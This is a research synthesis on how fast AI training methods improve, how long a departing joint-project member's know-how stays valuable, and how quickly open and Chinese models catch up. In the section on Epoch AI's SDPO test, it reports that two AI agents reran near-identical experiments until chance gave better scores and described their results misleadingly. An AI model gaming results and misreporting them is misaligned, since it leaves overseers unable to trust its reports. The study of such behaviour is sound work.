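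Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that Amodei's fourfold figure and the threefold estimates for training and for running models have little to do with each other, although Amodei's figure seems to confirm the other two. In Byrnes's view, the training estimate mostly reflects a few old inventions that became more valuable as developers used more compute, and the estimate for running models mostly reflects distilling large models into small ones.

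Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure involves double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and, because more chips are harder to coordinate, the share of their computing power that it uses falls from 60 to 40 per cent. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60. The company might call this a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but someone who had already counted the new chips at 60 per cent use would count the same gain twice by adding that improvement.

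Byrnes also finds the implied total implausible, because fourfold a year for seven years would be a 16,000-fold improvement. This argument is less persuasive, because Amodei cited a rate of 1.68-fold a year from his team's work in 2020 and said that progress had probably sped up a lot since then. If the rate rose steadily from 1.68 in 2020 to 4 in 2025, the total over those five years would be about 120-fold, compared with about 1,000-fold at a constant rate of 4. Byrnes considers this reading too generous to Amodei, but admits to having no experience of training language models.

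Byrnes's sanity check is more useful. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and a recent program called nanochat matches its performance for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six. That leaves a factor of 100 over seven years, or a little under twofold a year. Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) trained small models with the public methods and data of successive years. Multiplied together, the gains they found from 2019 to 2025 also come to a little under twofold a year.

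Both comparisons use models that are tiny by current standards, which may be why they give lower rates. Some methods are scale-dependent, meaning they save a larger share of the compute in bigger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a model for each piece of text. The design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

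Such a method produces a bigger gain when developers move to larger runs, even though nobody has invented anything new. Researchers comparing models several years apart will count the extra gain as progress in methods. Davidson thinks AI companies make this mistake less, because they probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in between. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

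The project's methods may save a departing member with limited compute much less than they save the project, because their benefit depends on scale and the member's training runs are smaller. But outsiders' new methods may also help the member less, so the know-how it took with it could go out of date more slowly than the frontier rate suggests.

### The current range

The main estimates measure different things over different periods:

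| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for pretraining, 2012–2023 | just under 3 | about 2 to 6; later 1.5 to 64 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training compute, progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | not given as a yearly rate |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running downloadable models, after hardware, 2024–2025 | about 3 | 1.5 to 6.8 on science questions |
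| Amodei | A company leader's guess, 2025 | about 4 | none |
| Analysis of December 2025 | Training compute for catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200, around a guess of 20 |
| Anson Ho | All training, including post-training, 2026 | about 10 | 2 to 50 |

After reviewing most of this evidence, Anson Ho made a personal best guess that AI methods become ten times more efficient each year. Ho gives an 80 per cent range and has little confidence in the estimate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough for that. Ho attributes much of the gain to better data and scale-dependent methods.

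Other recent work has not narrowed the range. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses threefold as a conservative figure and mentions an estimate of sixfold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, quotes 3- to 60-fold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modeled whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more chips or people. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the answer.

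The uncertainty matters just as much for a joint project. A fourfold advantage over outsiders would last two years if the outsiders' methods improved twofold a year, but only a little over four months if they improved fiftyfold a year.

AI methods may also be improving faster now than in the past. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined data OpenAI published on 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. The models' error in predicting a fixed sample of the company's code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Error also falls when a company uses more compute, so methods are not necessarily improving seven times faster. Calculating the efficiency gain would require knowing how much compute went into each model.

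AI's growing role in research is one reason to expect faster progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by the research organization METR. By her reading, the company's overall progress is already at least twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. If methods that used to improve threefold in a year now do so in six months, they improve ninefold in a year.

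### Hardware improves more slowly

A departing member can also make up for worse methods by buying better chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures use the performance on each chip's specification sheet, which real training runs may not achieve.

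Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives the same hardware trend and attributes the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute partly to developers using more chips and training for longer. A country that spent the same amount on new chips every year would get only the 49 per cent yearly improvement in hardware. It would need almost three years of that improvement to make up for lacking a method with a threefold efficiency gain, and almost six years for a tenfold one. Cheaper chips alone would therefore take years to cancel out a departing member's advantage, and its rivals would more likely catch up through better methods.

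### A rate of improvement is not a rate of depreciation

If methods improve tenfold a year, a 2026 recipe will need a hundred times as much compute as the best 2028 methods to reach the same capability, but it will still work as well as it did in 2026.

The yearly rate also includes gains that a departing member's staff could not reproduce from memory alone. If a project improves its models by buying better data or by generating training text with a stronger model, researchers will count the improvement as progress in methods. The departing staff may remember how the project selected or generated the text, but they would need to obtain the text again.

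These datasets also don't record when outsiders learned a method. They give a model's release date, which may be long after the company first used the techniques behind it. The company-specific advantages that Mertens and colleagues found are the closest thing to a measure of secrets, but each is an average over two and a half years. A company that was three times as efficient as its rivals throughout that period could have kept one technique secret the whole time, or it could have lost its secrets every few months and kept finding new ones. A researcher who left with its methods would have had an advantage for years in the first case but only for months in the second.

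## Controlled experiments: where the gains came from and how hard a missing method is to rebuild

A yearly rate of progress combines the gains from every method developers adopted that year, but departing staff take knowledge of particular methods with them. A few of those methods may account for most of the progress, and a few may stay useful for years. Researchers can look for them by training pairs of models that differ in one method and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same performance.

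The most detailed work of this kind is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as *The Price of Progress*. It tries to account for the progress that Ho and colleagues had estimated statistically, which comes to a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. The figures below come from the paper's latest revision unless otherwise stated.

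### Changing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach a fixed error in predicting text. They tested the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's weights based on its errors) and the schedule that sets the size of those adjustments at each stage. They also tested how the model represents word order, how it rescales numbers between layers, and which simple function it applies to them.

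Most of these changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The optimizer and the rescaling helped most, and the schedule made almost no difference. Gundlach and colleagues then combined all the improvements, including the switch from an older type of network to transformers. The result needed 7.9 times less compute than the old network, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times less. A project that valued a recipe by multiplying the gains measured for each part could therefore overestimate how much it would help a departing member.

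Gundlach and colleagues used other studies to estimate the gains from methods they did not test. They estimated about 2x from mixture of experts, up to 3x from better training text, and about 1.6x from better ways of splitting text into pieces. Even if these gains multiply fully with the measured 7.9x, the total is only about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

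Scale-dependent insights could fill the gap, because their benefit would hardly show in models this small. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the older type) in a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. For each type, they fitted an equation linking error L to training compute C:

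L = 1.9 + A/C^α

The constant 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model could remove, and α determines how fast the rest falls as compute grows. They found an α of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so transformers improve faster as compute grows.

To match an LSTM trained with C operations, a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The transformer's advantage, measured as the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute, therefore grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the larger scales typical of 2017, the fitted equations imply a factor of about 77.

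By contrast, four transformer components introduced after 2017 save a similar share of compute at every scale Gundlach and colleagues tested. They trained an early-style transformer without those components, and its α was 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's.

The Chinchilla rule is the other scale-dependent change. An earlier rule, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, put most of any extra compute into making the model larger. The Chinchilla paper showed that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla equations to calculate the compute penalty for following Kaplan's rule. The penalty is small at the scales Kaplan studied, but beyond about 10²³ FLOP it grows roughly with the square root of compute.

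Gundlach and colleagues then extended all these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget they assign to a notable model of 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7, and everything else 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because these gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms. Measured this way, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the total and the Chinchilla rule for 16 per cent, or 88 per cent together. The team's earlier abstract gave a total of 6,930 and a combined share close to 90 per cent, so the total has roughly halved but the share has barely changed.

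If this is right, the statistical estimates include a lot of efficiency growth that a departing member would keep. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs improves by about 63 per cent a year, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays at twofold. A country that left a joint project would go on using transformers, as outsiders do, and would get the same growing benefit as it added compute.

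### How much the extrapolation can bear

The factor of 352 is a projection, because nobody has trained an LSTM with 10²² FLOP. Anson Ho objects in Epoch AI's newsletter that Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves by about five orders of magnitude, and that scale dependence might itself change with scale. The total gain also depends heavily on the slopes of the curves. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two values of α a quarter larger or smaller, while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of it in every case.

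The LSTMs may also have underperformed because researchers have spent years learning how to set up large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope. As a precedent, they note that many researchers thought one simple optimizer was much worse for transformers until others found settings that made it nearly as good.

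A more serious gap for a joint project is that the experiments do not test better data or any kind of post-training. They cover methods only up to 2023 and compare models by how well they predict a fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. They also had to rely on published methods, so their list would omit any important insight that a company had kept secret since 2020.

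Methods can also do more than improve efficiency. Patel and Han suggest, based on their own experiments, that model research mattered mainly because it made larger training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out, and communication between chips slows training. A technique that prevents a failure on 100,000 chips may show no gain in a model that fits on one. Experiments on small models therefore probably understate the value of pipeline experience, since much of it concerns failures that occur only at scale.

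### The case for data

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of the improvement came from changes in training data. Millidge compares Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, with Alibaba's later Qwen3. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on loosely filtered web pages, whereas Alibaba trained Qwen3 on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions designed to raise its scores on standard tests. Llama 2 would probably be better at predicting obscure forum posts from 2008, but standard tests don't measure that.

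Spending on data also supports this. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. The right training signal can also save a lot of compute. In an old example of distillation, DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's language model BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities while using about 3 per cent of its training compute.

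Patel and Han tested the idea directly by training models with one year's public methods on another year's public text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from 2019 to 2025 text was worth a factor of 12, while moving from 2019 to 2025 methods was worth a factor of 3.7.

The 2019 collection consisted of about 9 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers had trained a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model. As Gundlach and colleagues also found, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. The separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold, but when Patel and Han changed the text and the methods together, they measured a gain of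 about 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

Byrnes guesses at a similar split. After allowing for cheaper hardware, a hundredfold improvement remains between GPT-2 and nanochat, and Byrnes attributes a factor of 8 to better text, 5 to better learning methods and 2.5 to more efficient use of the chips. GPT-2 was trained on pages linked from Reddit, and nanochat on a collection of educational pages. The comparison uses tests of reasoning and knowledge, on which educational text should help most.

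These results are consistent with those on transformers because the two sets of experiments measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues held the text fixed, so they could not have detected gains from better text. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their results leave out the gain from replacing LSTMs. They also warn that text quality may matter less in large models, which have room to learn from mediocre pages as well as good ones. If developers filter too strictly, they also run short of text for a large model and have to train it on the same pages many times.

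How long a data secret lasts depends on what kind of secret it is. Patel and Han report an observation by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training text could have come from simple trial and error, in which someone filters the text one way, trains a small model and checks its score. Outsiders with some spare chips, or with AI agents to run the trials, can repeat this without knowing in advance which filters work. Text that a company paid experts to write is harder to reproduce, both for outsiders and for employees who leave.

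### Tuning for particular chips

Knowledge of how to get the best performance from a particular chip goes out of date on a more predictable schedule, because a new generation of chips arrives about every two years. FlashAttention is a good example, because its developers have published and measured a new version for almost every generation.

A graphics processor has a small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units and a large, slow memory further away. The usual way to compute attention is to score every word of a passage against every other word, write the whole table of scores to the slow memory, and read it back for the next step. FlashAttention splits the table into blocks that fit in the fast memory and keeps running totals, so it never writes out the full table. Byrnes notes that the original version made some training setups three times as fast.

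That idea has lasted since 2022, but the code has not. Tri Dao, the lead author of the original, and several groups of colleagues have reported what share of a chip's peak speed each version reaches:

| Version | Chip | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | Nvidia A100 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | Nvidia A100 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | Nvidia H100 | about 35% |
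| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | Nvidia H100 | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | Nvidia B200 | up to 71% |

When engineers moved FlashAttention-2 from the A100 to the H100, the share of the chip's capacity it used fell by about half. The H100 can move data and multiply matrices at the same time, but only if the program uses new instructions that the older code lacked. For the B200, Nvidia doubled the speed of matrix multiplication without speeding up the unit that calculates exponentials, which attention also needs. That unit became the bottleneck, so the developers rewrote the code to calculate some of the exponentials elsewhere on the chip.

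Old code still has some value on a new chip. FlashAttention-2 ran roughly one and a half times as fast on the H100 as on the A100, even though it reached only 35 per cent of the H100's peak speed, because that peak is about three times the A100's. A departing member that took the code and then bought H100s would have got less than half of what the chips could do when computing attention, until it copied the next version. It could have done so for free, because Dao and colleagues publish their code.

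Secret tuning could still give a head start. FlashAttention-3 came out more than two years after Nvidia announced the H100, and a project that had written equally good code when the chips arrived would have been ahead for part of that time. Nvidia's own software had closed some of the gap by then. But the advantage is limited, because if outsiders already use 70 per cent of a chip's capacity, even perfect code can't be more than about 1.4 times as fast as theirs. Byrnes guesses that tuning can yield a factor of 20 over a careless first attempt, and perhaps a factor of 3 over the code engineers have some months later, after making the easy improvements. Engineers have to repeat this work for each new chip, so the gains don't accumulate.

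The NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest, shows how much such borrowing can contribute. Contestants try to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026 they set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. A researcher at METR (2026) used an AI coding tool to help sort the records by each idea's originality and source.

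Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted a factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented a factor of 1.6. One record came from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released library for writing variants of attention, which made training 30 per cent faster. Another came just from upgrading to a newer version of the general programming library. By METR's classification, shallow and moderate ideas together produced about 21 of the 31-fold gain. The speedrun is tiny by frontier standards, and it records only successes. Still, most of what these contestants needed was available to anyone who kept up with public work, and a departing member would have the same access.

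### Rebuilding a method from a description

Outsiders can also work a secret out for themselves, and several groups have used AI agents to test how hard that is.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, built their test from the early speedrun records. For each of 19 records, an agent received the previous record's program and had to make it faster. Some agents had no further help. Others received a hint about what the human contestants had changed, in the form of pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), a description in ordinary prose, or a short imitation of a research paper. Zhao and colleagues scored the agents by the fraction of the speed-up they recovered:

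fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

An agent scores 100 per cent if it matches the new record and zero if it changes nothing. Without hints, every agent scored less than 20 per cent on average. The table gives results for OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model overall. The ranges cover five ways of organizing the agent's search for a solution.

| Hint | Share of the speed-up recovered by o3-mini |
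|---|---|
| None | under 20% |
| Prose description | 16–26% |
| Imitation paper | 12–25% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| All three | 24–46% |

An agent given a rough prose description of what the contestants had done scored hardly better than one given no hint, while pseudocode outlining the actual steps at least doubled its score. This difference matters to a project deciding how much to tell each team, and it fits the RAND example in which Dr. Chen receives a summary instead of the full recipe. But the pattern did not hold for every model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well with each kind of hint, and DeepSeek's R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and broke the program.

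The FlexAttention record was especially hard. Neither o3-mini nor R1 recovered more than 10 per cent of it, and both did slightly worse when Zhao and colleagues gave them a guide to the FlexAttention library. Mistakes also accumulated in a test where o3-mini had to build each record on its own earlier program instead of the human one. Even with all three hints, it recovered about 60 per cent of the first speed-up, 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. A team that takes home notes but no working code might face the same problem, although experienced engineers would presumably catch many of the errors that defeated these agents.

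Those models are now well out of date. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a much larger test on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. It covers 153 runs by 18 models, and some runs lasted more than a week. The agents had no internet access and no hints, though they knew that a better method existed. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human program needed 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82 per cent of the gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36 per cent.

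If an outsider can close 82 per cent of the gap without help, the secret is worth at most the remaining 18 per cent plus the time it saves. Fable 5 took almost nine days to reach its best result and had closed only about 40 per cent of the gap after one day. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled something already in the research literature.

The good agents differed from the bad ones in how they ran experiments. Prime Intellect reports that nearly all of them found the same winning ideas, but weaker agents dropped an idea after a single unlucky run or blamed it for failures caused by their own bugs. Stronger agents repeated borderline tests, estimated how much results varied by chance, and retried rejected ideas after changing something else. Human research teams also learn these habits, which are part of pipeline experience. If the same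 pattern holds for them, a departing team's judgment about experiments may be worth more than its list of good ideas.

### Inventing a method nobody has described

A test by Epoch AI gave much worse results. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) chose a recent post-training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one, and Owen and Bye compared each model's improvement over the existing method with SDPO's.

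GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Owen and Bye compared it with SDPO after similar amounts of time. Even that small improvement seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both described their results misleadingly.

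Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a partial reconstruction of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to reconstruct it but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye also gave the original Fable 5 the text of the paper. Knowing the idea helped, but none of these attempts matched the published result.

Fable 5 did well in one test and failed in the other, probably because the tasks differ. In the speedrun, agents could try hundreds of changes with little compute, see a clear score after each, and draw on years of published work on optimizers. SDPO was a newer idea in an area where experiments are slower to run and harder to interpret. Owen and Bye tested only one method, so their percentages may not apply to others. But outsiders are likely to rediscover a secret sooner if its components are already public and trials take little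 compute, and later if it depends on an unfamiliar idea or very large experiments.

Unlike these agents, human outsiders can talk to one another, read new papers, hire people and work for months, and the best of them invented the methods in question. The time real companies have taken to match one another is separate evidence of how quickly outsiders can rebuild a method. But agents are improving. In 2025 every unaided agent recovered less than a fifth of the gain on one task, and in 2026 the best one recovered four-fifths on a closely related task. As agents improve further, secrets that outsiders can find by patient trial and error will probably lose their value sooner.

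### Insights that last, and whether anyone can spot them

The transformer has been in use for nine years and the Chinchilla rule for more than four. Developers have improved on both, but mostly by adding to them, so the durability argument is right that some insights keep their value for years. The slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured imply that rivals stuck with LSTMs would have fallen further behind as everyone used more compute. The earlier head-start model assumed that a departing member's advantage shrinks from the day it leaves. But if the member has a secret that is worth more at larger scale, its advantage could grow for as long as it kept adding chips and outsiders did not find the secret.

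The experiments show that nothing replaced the transformer in nine years, which is evidence of slow supersession. They don't show that it could have been kept secret that long, because Google published it and we can't tell how soon other researchers would have thought of it. The Chinchilla rule gives some indication. Researchers took two years to correct Kaplan's mistake, and Byrnes suggests two reasons: the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and finding it required a whole series of expensive runs. A country with few chips could not have run that search and would have gained a lot from being told the answer. A rival at the frontier could have found the answer itself, and would have had more reason to look as its training runs grew.

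Every insight known to have lasted this long is already public. Most of the other methods in these experiments give less than a twofold gain, need rewriting for the next chip, or can be found by anyone who runs enough trials. Slowing down a whole project to protect those methods would be hard to justify, but a project might reasonably accept a good deal of inconvenience to keep a new insight comparable to the transformer from leaking.

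It is hard to recognize such a method early enough. METR classed only one idea from the 77 speedrun records as a breakthrough. This was Muon, an optimizer that contestants introduced in the third record and Chinese developers later used in the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR could do so because Muon's later success was already known. Gundlach and colleagues point out that scale-dependent methods may look modest in small tests, and that some might even make small models worse. A project could train models of several sizes and check whether the gain grows, but a modest error in the slope was enough to move Gundlach and colleagues' own estimate from 485 to 35,860. By the time larger runs settled the question, many of the project's researchers would already know how the method worked.

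## Observed delays before outsiders match a new capability

The outsiders that would concern a joint project are rival companies, and AI agents are only a stand-in for them. These companies have been catching up with each other in public for several years. Researchers usually measure the delay by comparing closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. American companies make nearly all the best closed models, while most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies with much less compute.

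The head-start model depends on the diffusion lag, L, the time a project's methods take to reach outsiders. Nobody outside the companies can observe this lag directly. Researchers can instead observe how long followers take to reach the same test scores, which may be longer or shorter than the time they take to learn the methods.

### Looking back and looking forward

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the day an open model's weights became public with the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model resets it, so averages over time are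 higher than the figures for release days.

These figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. For a joint project, it is more useful to know how long outsiders will take to reach the project's current level, since that is when a member leaving today would lose its advantage. The two periods are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose the follower is 8 points behind, the leader gains 2 points a month and the follower gains 1. The leader was at the follower's level four months ago, but the follower will need eight months to reach the leader's current level.

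In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated both a backward-looking and a forward-looking lag for Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3, released in July. The backward-looking lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 8.6 months (range 7 to 10.6) after that model's limited launch in April. The forward-looking estimate based on the trend for all Chinese developers was 11 months.

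Moonshot seems to have got there slightly early. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index just under seven months after the Mythos launch, and scaling01 considers Fable 5 and Mythos Preview about equally capable. (The forecast used a different index, so this is only a rough check.)

The time outsiders need to reach the current frontier is not always longer than their present lag behind it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and finds open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If those rates held, open models would reach the present closed level in about three months.

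### The measured lags

Epoch AI's estimates use its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. The index statistically estimates each test's difficulty and each AI model's capability, so models evaluated on different tests can be compared on one scale. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it put the average at four months, or 8 ECI points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

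The measured delay depends heavily on the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from resampled test results, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher, the delay would be six months instead of four.

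Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That is more than twice the three-month figure for open models over much the same period, although nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. The difference is probably due in part to the matching rule, which in this comparison required scores within one point of each other. It is also partly due to Meta, an American company whose Llama models were among the best open ones for some of those years.

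The 14-month gap runs from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no Chinese model had surpassed it when Epoch AI made this comparison. In Epoch AI's later data, Kimi K2.5, which came out nine months after o3, scores slightly higher.

Governments may care more about particular dangerous abilities than about averages. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

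The lower end of AISI's range comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model four months older. The upper end comes from simulated attacks on whole computer networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also warns that neither result predicts how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

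CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 across five fields, including cybersecurity, science and software engineering. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, the longest lag among recent estimates.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
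| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months; 6 under a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months; range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models | about 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
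| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open model and closed models | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open model and closed models | 6 months |

### Is catching up getting faster?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that it is. They divide the history of language models into three eras. In each, a closed model introduces a new kind of ability and open models then catch up. They chose tests typical of each era, ran most of them themselves, and measured how long an open model took to match the first closed one.

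| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The 17-month period starts in March 2023, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time roughly halves with each era and call the pattern remarkably consistent. It is less consistent than they say, because the drop from 8.5 months to six is only about 30 per cent.

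The pattern also depends on which closed model represents each era. Cloutier and colleagues report that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o at the end of 2024, about seven and a half months after GPT-4o came out. Both models belong to the first era, so a comparison starting from GPT-4o would show no improvement between the first era and the second. The pattern depends on the choice of tests too. On Raschka's index, the original DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, but Cloutier and colleagues found it still 12 points short of o1-preview.

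Leading companies also now release models more often. The average gap between releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 51 days in the third. If the same progress comes in smaller steps, followers can match each step sooner without working any faster.

Other observers have not seen a steady decline. In February, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the gap was holding at about six months, and expected it to stay between six and nine. Epoch AI's average rose slightly between its two estimates. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extrapolated from a shrinking lag in *Prediction* and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

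Followers seem to catch up faster now than in 2023 and early 2024, when Chinese companies took 14 months to surpass GPT-4. The evidence since then is too mixed to support a forecast that the lag will vanish. Followers took longest to catch up after a leader introduced something new, so a project that used the average lag to value its most original ideas would probably undervalue them.

### How long single methods stayed exclusive

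OpenAI's reasoning method is the best-documented recent example. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, OpenAI had an early version, called Q*, by November 2023. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several laboratories produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

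Counted from November 2023, the method took 14 months to reach outsiders. For ten of those months, OpenAI had not shown anyone outside the company what the method could do, so the gap between release dates is only about four months.

Both figures need some adjustment. A researcher who left OpenAI in November 2023 would have taken an early idea, not the finished recipe for o1. Cloutier and colleagues point out that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computation when they answer, so rivals were partly prepared when o1 appeared. A team without that preparation may have needed more than four months.

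Buck and Anders have also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method. If so, OpenAI held one of the most valuable secrets in the field without knowing how few others had it.

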